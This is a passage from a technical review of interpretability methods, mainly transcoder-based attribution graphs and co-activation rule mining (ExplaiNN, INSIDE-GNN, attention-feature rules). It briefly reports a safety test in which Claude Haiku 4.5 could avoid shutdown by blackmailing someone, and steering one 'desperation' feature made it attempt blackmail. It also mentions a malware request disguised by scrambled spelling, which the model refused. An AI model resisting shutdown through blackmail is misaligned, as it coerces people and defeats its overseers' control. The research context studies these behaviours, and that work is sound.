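Error nodes have edges leading out but none leading in, so a researcher who traces a path back to one has to stop there. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of starting at an error node.

One of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts is "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence came from error nodes. With per-layer transcoders the score was 0.37, although the two graphs had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78).

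The gap probably arises because errors compound along a path, and graphs from per-layer transcoders have longer paths. If 80% of every node's input comes from nodes that the graph explains, then 64% of the influence is explained after two steps, but only 41% after four.

Errors can also hide the whole mechanism behind a response. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this.

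Making the replacement's outputs more accurate does not necessarily raise its replacement score. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, August 2025) is a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. They fine-tuned a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the full replacement's output probabilities closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

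### A transcoder that memorises

A transcoder replaces a computation in the original model, but many different computations can give the same result. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example in which a transcoder learns a different computation from the one the model uses.

The original network takes the absolute value of each input with two neurons:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

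Each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data, and the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where λ and b are constants. This feature recognises p and outputs p. The original network has no such mechanism and treats p like any other input.

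The feature forms because the sparsity penalty reduces the number of features p activates from three, one for each nonzero entry, to one. Olah found that memorisation depended on the number of times p was repeated multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

The wrong mechanism leads to wrong predictions near p. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature's activation at p is 3 − 2 = 1, which gives the right output. If x1 drops to 0.9, the activation drops to 0.9, and the feature's contribution to all three outputs also drops. In the original network, only the first output changes. A graph for p would therefore connect each of the three inputs to all three outputs, and six of those nine connections would be false.

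Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input. He added a penalty on the difference between the original network's Jacobian and the transcoder's:

‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating this in full would take a lot of computation, so he compared the two Jacobians' effects on random vectors, which gives the same result on average. The memorised feature disappeared, but the features for the three entries of p were still slightly off.

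Olah does not expect matching the Jacobian exactly to be the right target in real models. If a concept is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian also reflects the other concepts those neurons help represent, and a good transcoder should leave these out. A transcoder might also satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

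Per-layer transcoders can go wrong in this way only to a limited extent, because each one has to reproduce the output of a single MLP block from that block's real input. A cross-layer transcoder can go further wrong, because its features in an early layer can supply the output of a much later MLP block.

### Rewarded for skipping a step

In February 2026, researchers argued that the training penalty encourages cross-layer transcoders to use this freedom to skip steps. The penalty on a feature depends on the combined length of all its decoder vectors. If the other constants are 1, an active feature that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1), or about 0.76. If it writes an equally long vector to a second layer, the combined length rises to √2 and the penalty to about 0.89. This adds only 0.13, while activating a separate feature in the second layer would add another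 0.76.

The transcoder therefore incurs a smaller penalty if an early feature predicts the later layer's output directly, as F does in the five-unit example. To test this, the researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. The first layer computed whether exactly one of a and b was on, and did the same for c and d. The second layer computed whether both conditions held. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the network perfectly without activating any feature in the second layer, because its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

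The researchers also looked for signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model recites a software licence in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, where the recitation looked like pure memorisation.

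This is good evidence that the cross-layer graph left out something the model can use. The evidence that the penalty caused the omission is weaker, because the two Gemma transcoders came from different training projects and nobody knows the true circuit.

Some readers saw the licence example as one missed feature rather than a general fault. Another objection was that the toy network had been tested only on inputs where both mechanisms agree, when the important question is whether the graph makes wrong predictions on other inputs. The five-unit example shows that it can, since F gives the wrong output when x1 is 2.

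The simplest remedy would be to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that adding a second vector incurs the same penalty as adding a second feature. Someone who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

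Ameisen and colleagues had already described a similar trade-off in 2025. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter cross-layer graph does not show it.

### What other groups found

Researchers can also check the method on a behaviour already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the greater-than task, for which earlier work on GPT-2 small had found MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

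The graph identified relevant features without the earlier study's interventions, but the resulting account was messier. The feature with the largest effect on "18" raised the scores of high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 1711. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task. A fourth, which was fairly influential, promoted small numbers.

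Goodfire suggests that choosing features from a single prompt may have included irrelevant ones, and that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The comparison also relies on what each feature adds to the logits, so it can't show whether GPT-2 itself uses these narrow rules.

In a joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings, mostly on small models. For example, Gemma 2 2B also got from Dallas to Austin through Texas, alongside a shortcut that skipped Texas. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that mark where a clause ends. In "Because the suspect changed the file", these features help determine whether the model treats "the file" as the object of "changed" or as the subject of the next clause. Changing them altered how the model continued the sentence.

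These replications show that the findings do not depend on Anthropic's code or on one model. They are less informative about faithfulness, because groups that use the same kind of transcoder and penalty may make the same errors. The reviewers found that cross-layer transcoders generally had higher, though not dramatically higher, replacement scores than per-layer ones of similar size. That score measures how much of the graph connects back to the prompt, and a skipped step would not lower it.

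### Predicting which feature steers the model

If a transcoder's connections reflect the original model, they should help predict the effects of changing a feature. In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested this on features that looked alike but had different effects.

Two such features were active when researchers asked the model for the color of grass. Both responded to text about green and raised the scores of words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The researchers looked at which later features each one fed, ranking the connections by their virtual weights, adjusted for how often the connected features are active together. The second feature mostly fed features for numerical color codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF,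 the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
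|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Text, and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text, and the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped slightly more than the promoted words did. From the first row to the last, the right feature's average position in a group of four improves from about 2.4 to about 2.1. With only ten groups, the true benefit could be quite different. The result suggests that the connections carry some information about the original model, but they leave most of the prediction problem unsolved.

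The researchers also tried this on a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one fed into features for acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature, but not the others, made the model attempt blackmail.

### What a graph leaves out

Even a faithful graph describes only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to a record of a program's execution, because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain separate features for particular combinations of digits. The reviewers say transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate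 features like these, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

Virtual weights might describe the model more generally, but many of them may be interference. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features in the 18-layer model. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

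Because an attribution graph treats attention weights as fixed, it leaves out the main step when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model outputs "B" because a feature marks B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. QK attributions address part of this problem, and Neuronpedia now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with separate nodes for attention.

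People also make mistakes when they label features. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible questions, so Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels against every one. They found that a feature they had labeled as representing any sum ending in 5 represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can check a label like "harmful requests" against every possible input. Labels can also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them.

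An attribution graph omits inactive features, even though their inactivity can help explain the model's output. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that the names of familiar people suppress. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing why these features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a fictional Michael Batkin. Without a good comparison, a researcher would have to guess which of tens of millions of inactive features to add to the graph.

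### Use in safety assessments

In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a report on the model, Anthropic says it "experimented with" attribution graphs, autoencoder features and other methods as practical tools in its pre-release alignment assessment. This does not imply that a graph determined whether or how Anthropic released the model.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a simpler approach. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that mattered for a behaviour. This can identify a feature for "strategic manipulation", for example, without tracing which earlier features activated it.

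## Mining rules of co-activation from recorded activity

Rule mining needs only a record of which units were active on which inputs, whereas the methods described so far use a network's weights, its gradients or changes to its activity. *What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) applied rule mining to image classifiers with an algorithm called ExplaiNN, which searches for co-activation rules. These are written X → Y, where X (the antecedent) and Y (the consequent) are sets of units in two different layers. Such a rule means that the units in Y are usually active when the units in X are.

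Researchers could already generate an image that strongly activates any group of neurons they chose, but they wanted a way to find which neurons were worth studying together. A layer of 4,000 neurons contains about 8 million pairs and over 10 billion sets of three, far too many to try.

### Turning activity into ones and zeros

ExplaiNN's input is a table with one row for each image and one column for each unit in the two layers. Fischer and colleagues fill the table by running the network on a dataset and writing 1 where a unit's activation is above zero and 0 elsewhere. In a convolutional layer, each channel at each place in the image gets its own column, so a rule can show where in the image a channel is active.

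Zero is a natural cut-off for ReLU units, which are exactly zero when inactive. A cut-off is harder to choose for neurons with smooth functions such as GELU, which are almost never exactly zero. The table also doesn't record how strongly a unit was active. In the five-unit network, D is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 4 when both are 2, but the table shows a 1 in either case. Fischer and colleagues accept this loss of information because it allows simple statements about which units are on.

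### Why ordinary rule mining returns too many rules

Association-rule mining began with shopping records, where a typical rule is that people who buy bread usually buy butter. The standard approach scores each rule X → Y by its support, the share of rows that contain both X and Y, and its confidence, the share of rows with X that also contain Y. On the four inputs to the five-unit network, D → A has a support of 1/4 and a confidence of 1. The reverse rule, A → D, has the same support but a confidence of 1/2, because A is also active when x2 is off.

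A standard miner returns every rule whose support and confidence exceed chosen thresholds, which produces a very large number of rules. Suppose ten units in one layer and ten in another are always active on the same images. Any nonempty subset of the first ten can be the antecedent and any nonempty subset of the second ten can be the consequent, which gives 1,023 × 1,023 = 1,046,529 rules that all describe the same fact. These rules have identical support and confidence, so raising the thresholds either keeps them all or removes them all.

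This happens with real data too. In his doctoral thesis, *More than the sum of its parts*, Fischer (2022) compared GRAB, a predecessor of ExplaiNN, with other rule miners on ordinary datasets. The others returned thousands of rules, and sometimes millions, even for very small datasets. According to Fischer and colleagues, Tran and d'Avila Garcez had earlier run into the same explosion in the number of rules when they mined all sufficiently strong rules from deep belief networks, an older type of network.

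### Choosing rules by the length of a description

ExplaiNN avoids the flood by scoring the whole set of rules at once. It uses the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Imagine sending the table to someone who has no copy of it. The sender may first state some rules and then use them to shorten the rest of the message. The best set of rules minimises

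total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the rules M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to send the table D once the receiver has the rules. A redundant rule adds to the first term without reducing the second, so the best set leaves it out.

Without rules, the sender lists the images on which each unit is active, one unit at a time. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k images out of n. If Y is a single unit active on 20 of 100 images, there are C(100, 20) possible lists, and specifying one takes log₂ C(100, 20) ≈ 69 bits.

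A rule X → Y helps because the receiver already knows where X is active. The sender specifies on which of those images Y is active too, then lists the images on which Y is active without X. Suppose X is active on n_X images, Y on n_Y and both on n_XY. Then sending Y costs

log₂ C(n_X, n_XY) + log₂ C(n, n_Y − n_XY)

If X and Y are each active on 20 images and share 18 of them, this is log₂ C(20, 18) + log₂ C(100, 2), or 7.6 + 12.3 ≈ 20 bits.

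Stating the rule takes about 9 more bits. If X and Y are the only units in the table, identifying each one takes 1 bit. The number of rules, the number of units in X and the number in Y take about 1.5 bits each, and the number of images on which the rule holds takes about 2.7. The total for Y is therefore about 29 bits, 40 fewer than without the rule.

The next table repeats the calculation for other overlaps. If X and Y were unrelated, they would share about 4 images.

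| Images shared by X and Y | Bits to send Y with the rule | Bits including the rule itself | Shorter than 69 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72 | 82 | no |
| 10 | 61 | 71 | no |
| 11 | 58 | 67 | yes |
| 18 | 20 | 29 | yes |

The rule becomes worthwhile at 11 shared images, a confidence of 55%. Nobody chose this threshold, and it depends on the amount of data. With a million images in the same proportions, the space needed to state the rule would hardly matter, and a confidence just over 40% would be enough.

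A rule with several units in its consequent can save more bits, because one list of images covers them all. The paper's supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, gives an example with four units and 100 rows. A is active in 40 rows, B in 35 and C in 33, and all three are active together in 30. Sending B and C separately takes about 178 bits. With the rule A → {B, C}, sending them takes 73 bits, plus 13 for the rule. The total description length falls from 375.92 to 284.44 bits.

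The five-unit network shows a side effect of looking for the shortest description. Suppose the record holds 25 copies of each of the four inputs, and the antecedents come from the later layer, D and E. Listing A, B or C on its own takes 96 bits. The rule E → {A, B} has no exceptions, and with it A and B together take only the 14 bits needed to state the rule. The rule D → C reduces the bits needed for C from 96 to 78 and takes about 11 to state, so it also belongs in the set.

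The rule D → A also has no exceptions, but adding it would lengthen the description because E already accounts for all of A's activity. The shortest description therefore leaves out the real connection from A to D and instead links A to E, which A doesn't feed.

### Rules that tolerate missing units

A strict rule applies only when every unit in its antecedent is active, and it holds only when every unit in its consequent is active too. Large groups of units rarely meet these conditions in practice. If five units should all be on for a set of images, but each is independently off for 10% of them, all five are on for only 59% of the images, while at least four are on for 92%.

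ExplaiNN therefore gives each rule two more numbers, l and k. The rule applies when at least l units of X are active, and it holds when at least k units of Y are. The receiver then has only an approximate table, so the sender must also send corrections. Loosening a rule shortens the description only if the rule then holds on enough extra images to save more bits than the corrections use. ExplaiNN tries the possible values of l and k and keeps those that give the shortest total description.

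Setting l to 1 turns "and" into "or", which ExplaiNN needs for class labels. Each image in the dataset has only one label, so a rule that required the labels "pug" and "Pekinese" together would never apply. With l = 1, the rule applies to images of either breed and can identify the neurons that both have in common. GRAB could not express such rules.

### A greedy search

Even two layers of ten units allow about a million strict rules, and any subset of those rules could be the best set. Fischer and colleagues also found that the description length lacks the mathematical properties that would guarantee a good result from a simple search. ExplaiNN therefore makes the best available improvement at each step, which may not lead to the shortest description overall.

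ExplaiNN starts with rules that have one unit in the consequent. For each such unit y, it computes the confidence of x → y for every unit or label x in the other layer, discards any x whose confidence is at or below a threshold θ, and sorts the rest. Suppose θ is 0.5 and a neuron is active on 90% of pug images, 80% of Pekinese images and 10% of sports-car images. ExplaiNN discards "sports car", then tests "pug" and "pug or Pekinese" as antecedents and keeps whichever shortens the description more.

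ExplaiNN then merges rules. If a second neuron also has the antecedent "pug or Pekinese", one rule with both neurons in its consequent may be shorter than two separate rules. A second threshold, µ, limits how many units or labels the antecedents of merged rules may differ by. When they differ, ExplaiNN tries both their union and their intersection. The search stops when no merge shortens the description.

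Both thresholds mainly save time. A θ of zero and an unlimited µ would allow the widest search and the shortest descriptions. A researcher can also use the thresholds to exclude rules of no interest, but a high θ can exclude good rules too. If someone mined the five-unit network forwards, from A and C to D, A alone and C alone would each predict D with a confidence of only 0.5. A θ of 0.5 would discard both rules, although D is always active when A and C are active together.

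According to Fischer, the worst-case running time grows with the fourth power of the number of units in the consequent's layer, so the search could take 16 times as long if that layer doubled in size. In practice the search was much faster and could handle several thousand neurons. On ordinary computers it took minutes for small networks and up to six hours for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules, which is few enough to browse but still a lot to interpret.

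### Recovering planted rules

To test the search on data with known rules, Fischer and colleagues generated tables with 10,000 rows and planted between 10 and 500 rules in each. Each rule had up to five units on each side, applied to 2–8% of rows and had a confidence between 0.5 and 1. They also added five irrelevant columns and flipped 0.1% of the entries at random. When the units in each antecedent were mutually exclusive, as class labels are, ExplaiNN recovered most of the planted rules exactly and returned no redundant ones.

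In a second test, the units in an antecedent occurred together, and Fischer and colleagues flipped up to 10% of all entries. At 10%, a unit active in 500 of the 10,000 rows would lose about 50 true activations and gain about 950 false ones. They report that ExplaiNN still performed well when the noise nearly equalled the signal.

These tests support ExplaiNN's search and scoring. But Fischer and colleagues planted exactly the kind of rules that ExplaiNN looks for, so the tests can't show that such rules are the best way to describe a trained network's activity.

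### Strokes shared between digits

Fischer and colleagues then mined a small network with two convolutional layers that classifies handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. They looked for rules from the ten labels to positions in each channel, so each rule's consequent was a patch of the image where the channel was usually active.

For one channel in the first layer, the rules picked out curves and strokes that several digits share, such as the stroke at the top left of 4 and 9. Averaging the channel's activity over each class only gave a picture of each digit, and an image generated to activate the channel looked like a maze. A channel in the second layer appeared to detect horizontal edges, and one group of its positions matched the top stroke of 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. Another channel in the first layer was active around the digits instead of on them.

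Here the rules add spatial detail. A rule with several labels in its antecedent marks the strokes that those digits share. The average map for a single digit does not separate these from the strokes unique to that digit.

### Dog faces, huskies and malamutes

The larger experiments used VGG-S, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Fischer and colleagues mined rules from its labels to neurons in FC7, its last hidden layer. For each rule, they used an existing method to generate an image that strongly activates the neurons in the consequent, then looked for what the image had in common with the labels.

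| Labels in the antecedent | Neurons in the consequent | What Fischer and colleagues saw in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Seven dog breeds, including pug, Pekinese and Shih-Tzu | 5 | The characteristic face of these breeds |
| Red fox, lesser panda | 2 | The shape and red colour of the ears |
| Tiger beetle, damselfly | 2 | Insect legs and a shiny turquoise body |
| Jackfruit, squirrel monkey | 2 | A round shape with a distinct pattern |
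| Cabbage butterfly, sulphur butterfly, agaric mushroom | 3 | Dotted wings that resemble a mushroom's cap |

The dog-face rule is the clearest case for studying neurons in groups. Images generated from each of its five neurons separately gave little idea of what the rule represented, but the image generated from all five together showed a dog's face. Rules with more neurons generally gave sharper images.

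Rules can also separate classes that look alike. Siberian huskies and malamutes have similar black-and-white coats, heads and ears. ExplaiNN found one group of neurons for both breeds, one for huskies alone and one for malamutes alone. Fischer and colleagues saw the shared features in the image for the first group. They saw a sharper head with more pointed ears in the husky image and fluffier fur in the malamute image.

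A single class can also have several rules. The Great Dane has three, and the images generated from them showed different coat colours and patterns. An image generated from the label alone mixed these and was hard to interpret. GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, had similar rules, including one for four breeds of curly-haired dog, but the generated images were less clear.

Their evidence here is visual, apart from an experiment in which they removed weights. They knew the labels when they described the images, and someone who knows that a picture stands for jackfruit and squirrel monkeys will probably find something the two share. In a stricter test, people would match images to rules without seeing the labels. ExplaiNN found the grouping in the activity record before anyone generated an image, so the grouping does not depend on how anyone interprets a picture.

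### Following rules from the labels to the convolutional layer

Fischer and colleagues chained rules backward through VGG-S, starting from its output. They first mined rules from the labels to FC7. They then used the groups of neurons in the consequents of those rules as antecedents for rules to FC6, the layer before FC7, and repeated the step from FC6 to CONV5, the last convolutional layer. The arrows in these rules therefore point against the flow of signals through the network.

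For the label "totem pole", the groups in FC7 and FC6 produced images that resembled the carved animals on such poles. In CONV5, the rules picked out groups of positions in several channels. Some responded to thin or wide vertical structures in the centre of the image, and others to roof-like shapes and eyes near the top. These are plausible parts of a totem pole, in the places where they usually appear in photographs.

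Another chain covered nine dog breeds, including the borzoi and the saluki. The images for FC7 and FC6 showed animals from the side. In CONV5, some groups responded to shapes like paws and legs at the bottom of the image, and others to horizontal edges like a dog's back. Groups near the top responded to shapes resembling dogs' faces and clouds. The training photographs often show these breeds from the side, and Fischer and colleagues took the chain as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network relies on details of its training set. Confirming this would require comparing the network's accuracy on dogs photographed from the side and from the front.

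A chain is also less certain than its separate rules. Suppose a group in FC7 is active on 1,000 images, 40 of which show totem poles, and a group in FC6 is active on the other 960 but on none of the 40. The rule from FC7 to FC6 has a confidence of 96%. Joining it to the rule from "totem pole" to the FC7 group would wrongly suggest that the FC6 group is active for totem poles. A researcher can check for this by counting how often all the groups in the chain are active together on images with the original label.

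### What changed when the network learned flowers

Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on a new task. Fischer and colleagues compared the original VGG-S with a version fine-tuned on 8,000 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. They mined rules linking the flower labels to neurons in the last hidden layer of the fine-tuned network, then generated images for the same neurons in both networks.

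The two sets of images were almost identical in shape and pattern, but those from the fine-tuned network had more intense colours. Both sets still contained animal-like features such as eyes or beaks. Fischer and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had mostly changed how the network routes existing information to its output, and had added few new features.

This is a reasonable reading of the images, but the researchers judged similarity by eye and showed a selection of the rules. Two neurons can also produce similar images but differ in how often they are active on real photographs. The result is best taken as a hypothesis about this network. Comparing the two networks' activations and weights could test it.

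### Activation rules in graph networks

A graph neural network gives each node of the input graph, such as an atom in a molecule, a vector and updates it in every layer using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, built a table with one row for each node and one column for each vector entry. Their method, INSIDE-GNN, looks for sets of entries that are active together at a node mainly when the network assigns the graph to one class rather than the other.

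The antecedent is therefore always in a hidden layer and the consequent is always the network's decision, with no rules between hidden layers. INSIDE-GNN requires every entry in the antecedent to be active, whereas ExplaiNN can accept most of them or any one. It also chooses rules one at a time instead of scoring the whole set. The score for a rule A → c is

interest = (surprise in graphs of class c − surprise in graphs of the other class) / (1 + 0.6 × number of entries in A)

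when the two classes are the same size. With classes of different sizes, INSIDE-GNN weights the two terms so that the larger class does not dominate.

To measure surprise, INSIDE-GNN estimates how likely each entry is to be active at each node. The less likely the entries in A are to be active, the more bits of surprise a graph contributes when they are all active together. In one small example, a rule with two entries holds in two graphs of its own class and in no graphs of the other class. The two graphs contribute 3.13 bits, so the rule scores 3.13/2.2, or about 1.4. After choosing a rule, INSIDE-GNN sets the probabilities of the activations that the rule describes to 1, so the same rule would then score zero and near-copies of it would score little.

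INSIDE-GNN finds rules one at a time by branch and bound, a search that skips any combination that cannot beat the best rule found so far. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues applied it to networks with three layers and 20 entries per node, keeping at most ten rules for each layer and class. Each network therefore had at most 60 rules, far fewer than ExplaiNN often returns. The search took a few minutes for artificial graphs and up to two days for a set of protein graphs averaging 268 nodes.

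They then trained a decision tree that received only the number of nodes supporting each rule, and they report that it reproduced the networks' decisions with high accuracy. So the few rules they kept contain much of the information needed to predict those decisions. To make the rules readable, they also searched for structures that often surround the supporting nodes, such as a particular group of connected atoms.

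### Communities of neurons within one layer

Some researchers look for groups of active neurons without mining rules. Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, drew a graph of the neurons in one layer. For each class, they took the 50 neurons with the highest average activation. They connected each pair with an edge weighted by the share of that class's images on which both neurons were above their own averages, then summed the weights over all classes.

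Mostafa and Mondal looked for communities in this graph, meaning sets of neurons with more connections among themselves than to the rest. The connections have no direction and stay within one layer, so they cannot form a chain from the output back to the input. They also asked whether communities become clearer as a network learns. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the number of neurons in one digit's top 50 that it shared with no other digit rose from 20 early in training to 30 at the end.

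Modularity measures how clear the communities are by comparing the connections inside them with those expected in a random graph. In the second layer of the digit network, one version of modularity correlated at 0.77 with training accuracy across 20 points in training. But the correlation was still 0.48 with shuffled labels, although that network reached only 12% accuracy. In the first layer, the correlation was 0.36 with the original labels and −0.63 with shuffled labels. Many quantities change steadily during training, so a correlation over time is weak evidence that clearer communities make a network more accurate.

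### Rules for attention features

Fischer and colleagues left language models to future work. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues later wrote rules for features in GPT-2 small, but they derived them from the model's weights and gradients, not from co-activation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head and tried to use features in the head's input to explain when each output feature is active.

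Their basic rule, which they call a skip-gram rule, has the form "[If] … [then] → u". The output feature u is active when the current token is "then" and "If" appeared earlier. The rule depends on two scores for each pair of a key feature k at the earlier token and a query feature q at the current one:

attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

value score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

Here d_q and d_k are the directions of the two input features, and u is the output feature's encoder vector. The attention score is the same product as in Kamath and colleagues' QK attributions, except that Friedman and colleagues left out the features' activations on a single prompt because they wanted descriptions that hold across prompts. A positive value score means that attending to k activates the output feature.

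There are too many pairs of features to examine them all, so the search covered only the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. The resulting 10,000 pairs were ranked either by the product of their value and attention scores or by a gradient measured on a small sample of text. Ranking by gradient identified more of the places where the output feature was active and needed fewer rules, but it also gave more false alarms.

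A head can also attend to a token whose value score is negative, which suppresses the output feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. For example, one feature is active on "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature becomes less active. Someone who looked only at the texts that most activate this feature would see web addresses but have no reason to notice that Twitter's are missing.

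Competition between the two kinds of rule can make a feature depend on counts. Suppose a head divides its attention equally among all tokens of two kinds, one with a value score of 1 and the other with a value score of −1. With three tokens of the first kind and one of the second, the head's output is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. With equal numbers, it is zero. The feature is then active only when the first kind outnumbers the second. Friedman and colleagues found a few features in GPT-2 small that seem to depend on counts, including one in the first layer that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

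To test the skip-gram rules, they sampled 100 features from each head. For each feature, they took the 100 texts that activated it most and 100 random texts that didn't activate it, and held out half of these for evaluation. They report that about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though features in later layers needed more rules and the rules fit them less closely. The test is easier than ordinary use because it leaves out texts that activate a feature only weakly.

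Absence rules seem to be common, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many features have a suppressing token of this kind, from over a quarter to a majority. The suppression itself is better established. Friedman and colleagues took texts that activated a first-layer feature and added one to four copies of the suppressing word to the start. The feature's average activation fell further with each copy.

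ExplaiNN's rules could not express this behaviour even if someone recorded the same features, because both sides of a rule list only active units. A miner could add an "off" column for each unit, but this would double the width of the table. Most features are off on most tokens, so nearly all the new columns would be almost full of ones, and many rules between them would have high confidence but be meaningless.

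## What co-activation rules add to causal tracing and what they cannot show

The five-unit network has three real connections between its two layers: A to D, C to D and B to E. The next table lists every pair that could be connected, with the confidence of the co-activation rule in each direction over the four on/off inputs, then the weight. The last column shows how much setting the earlier unit to zero lowers the later unit's activation at x1 = x2 = 1.

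| Pair | Confidence, earlier → later | Confidence, later → earlier | Weight | Fall in the later unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, D | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, E | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The rule A → E has no exceptions even though A does not feed E, and the rule A → D fails half the time even though A feeds D. Tracing back from D with rules gives {A, B, C}, but B does not feed D. No confidence threshold can fix this, because the real connection from A to D has the same two confidences as the false one from B to D.

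### Common causes

A and E are active together because x1 drives both. Statisticians often deal with a common cause by comparing cases in which it has the same value, but that fails here because A and E don't vary among cases with the same x1.

As with A and B, more data would not help. Even a proof that the rule A → E holds for every possible input would not show that A and E are connected. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes a related distinction between circuits, which are subgraphs of the network, and the patterns of active and inactive neurons to which other researchers have applied formal verification.

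More elaborate statistics can have the same problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse regression to learn how autoencoder features depend on one another, because testing so many by intervention would take too much computation. A regression that predicts E from A, B and C would fit equally well whether it used A or B, since the two never differ.

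In photographs, the common cause is often something in the scene. The chain of rules that Fischer and colleagues found for nine dog breeds included groups that respond to cloud-like shapes. The same rules would appear whether the network uses clouds as evidence for these breeds or the photographs just show dogs outdoors.

### Joint conditions

The rule A → D fails half the time because D also requires C to be active. The rule {A, C} → D has no exceptions, but neither does {B, C} → D, since B is active whenever A is.

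Rules that run backwards from D find both of its real inputs without anyone testing combinations, though they also include B. This works because D needs both inputs. If either A or C were enough to activate D, then A → D and C → D would always hold, but D → A and D → C would each hold in only two of the three cases where D is active. Backward rules are therefore better at finding inputs that are all necessary, and forward rules at finding inputs that are each sufficient.

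Interventions have a similar asymmetry. Testing whether an input is necessary can miss inputs that are each sufficient on their own, while a test for sufficiency can miss inputs that are all necessary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to sort connections into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates (whose inputs add up).

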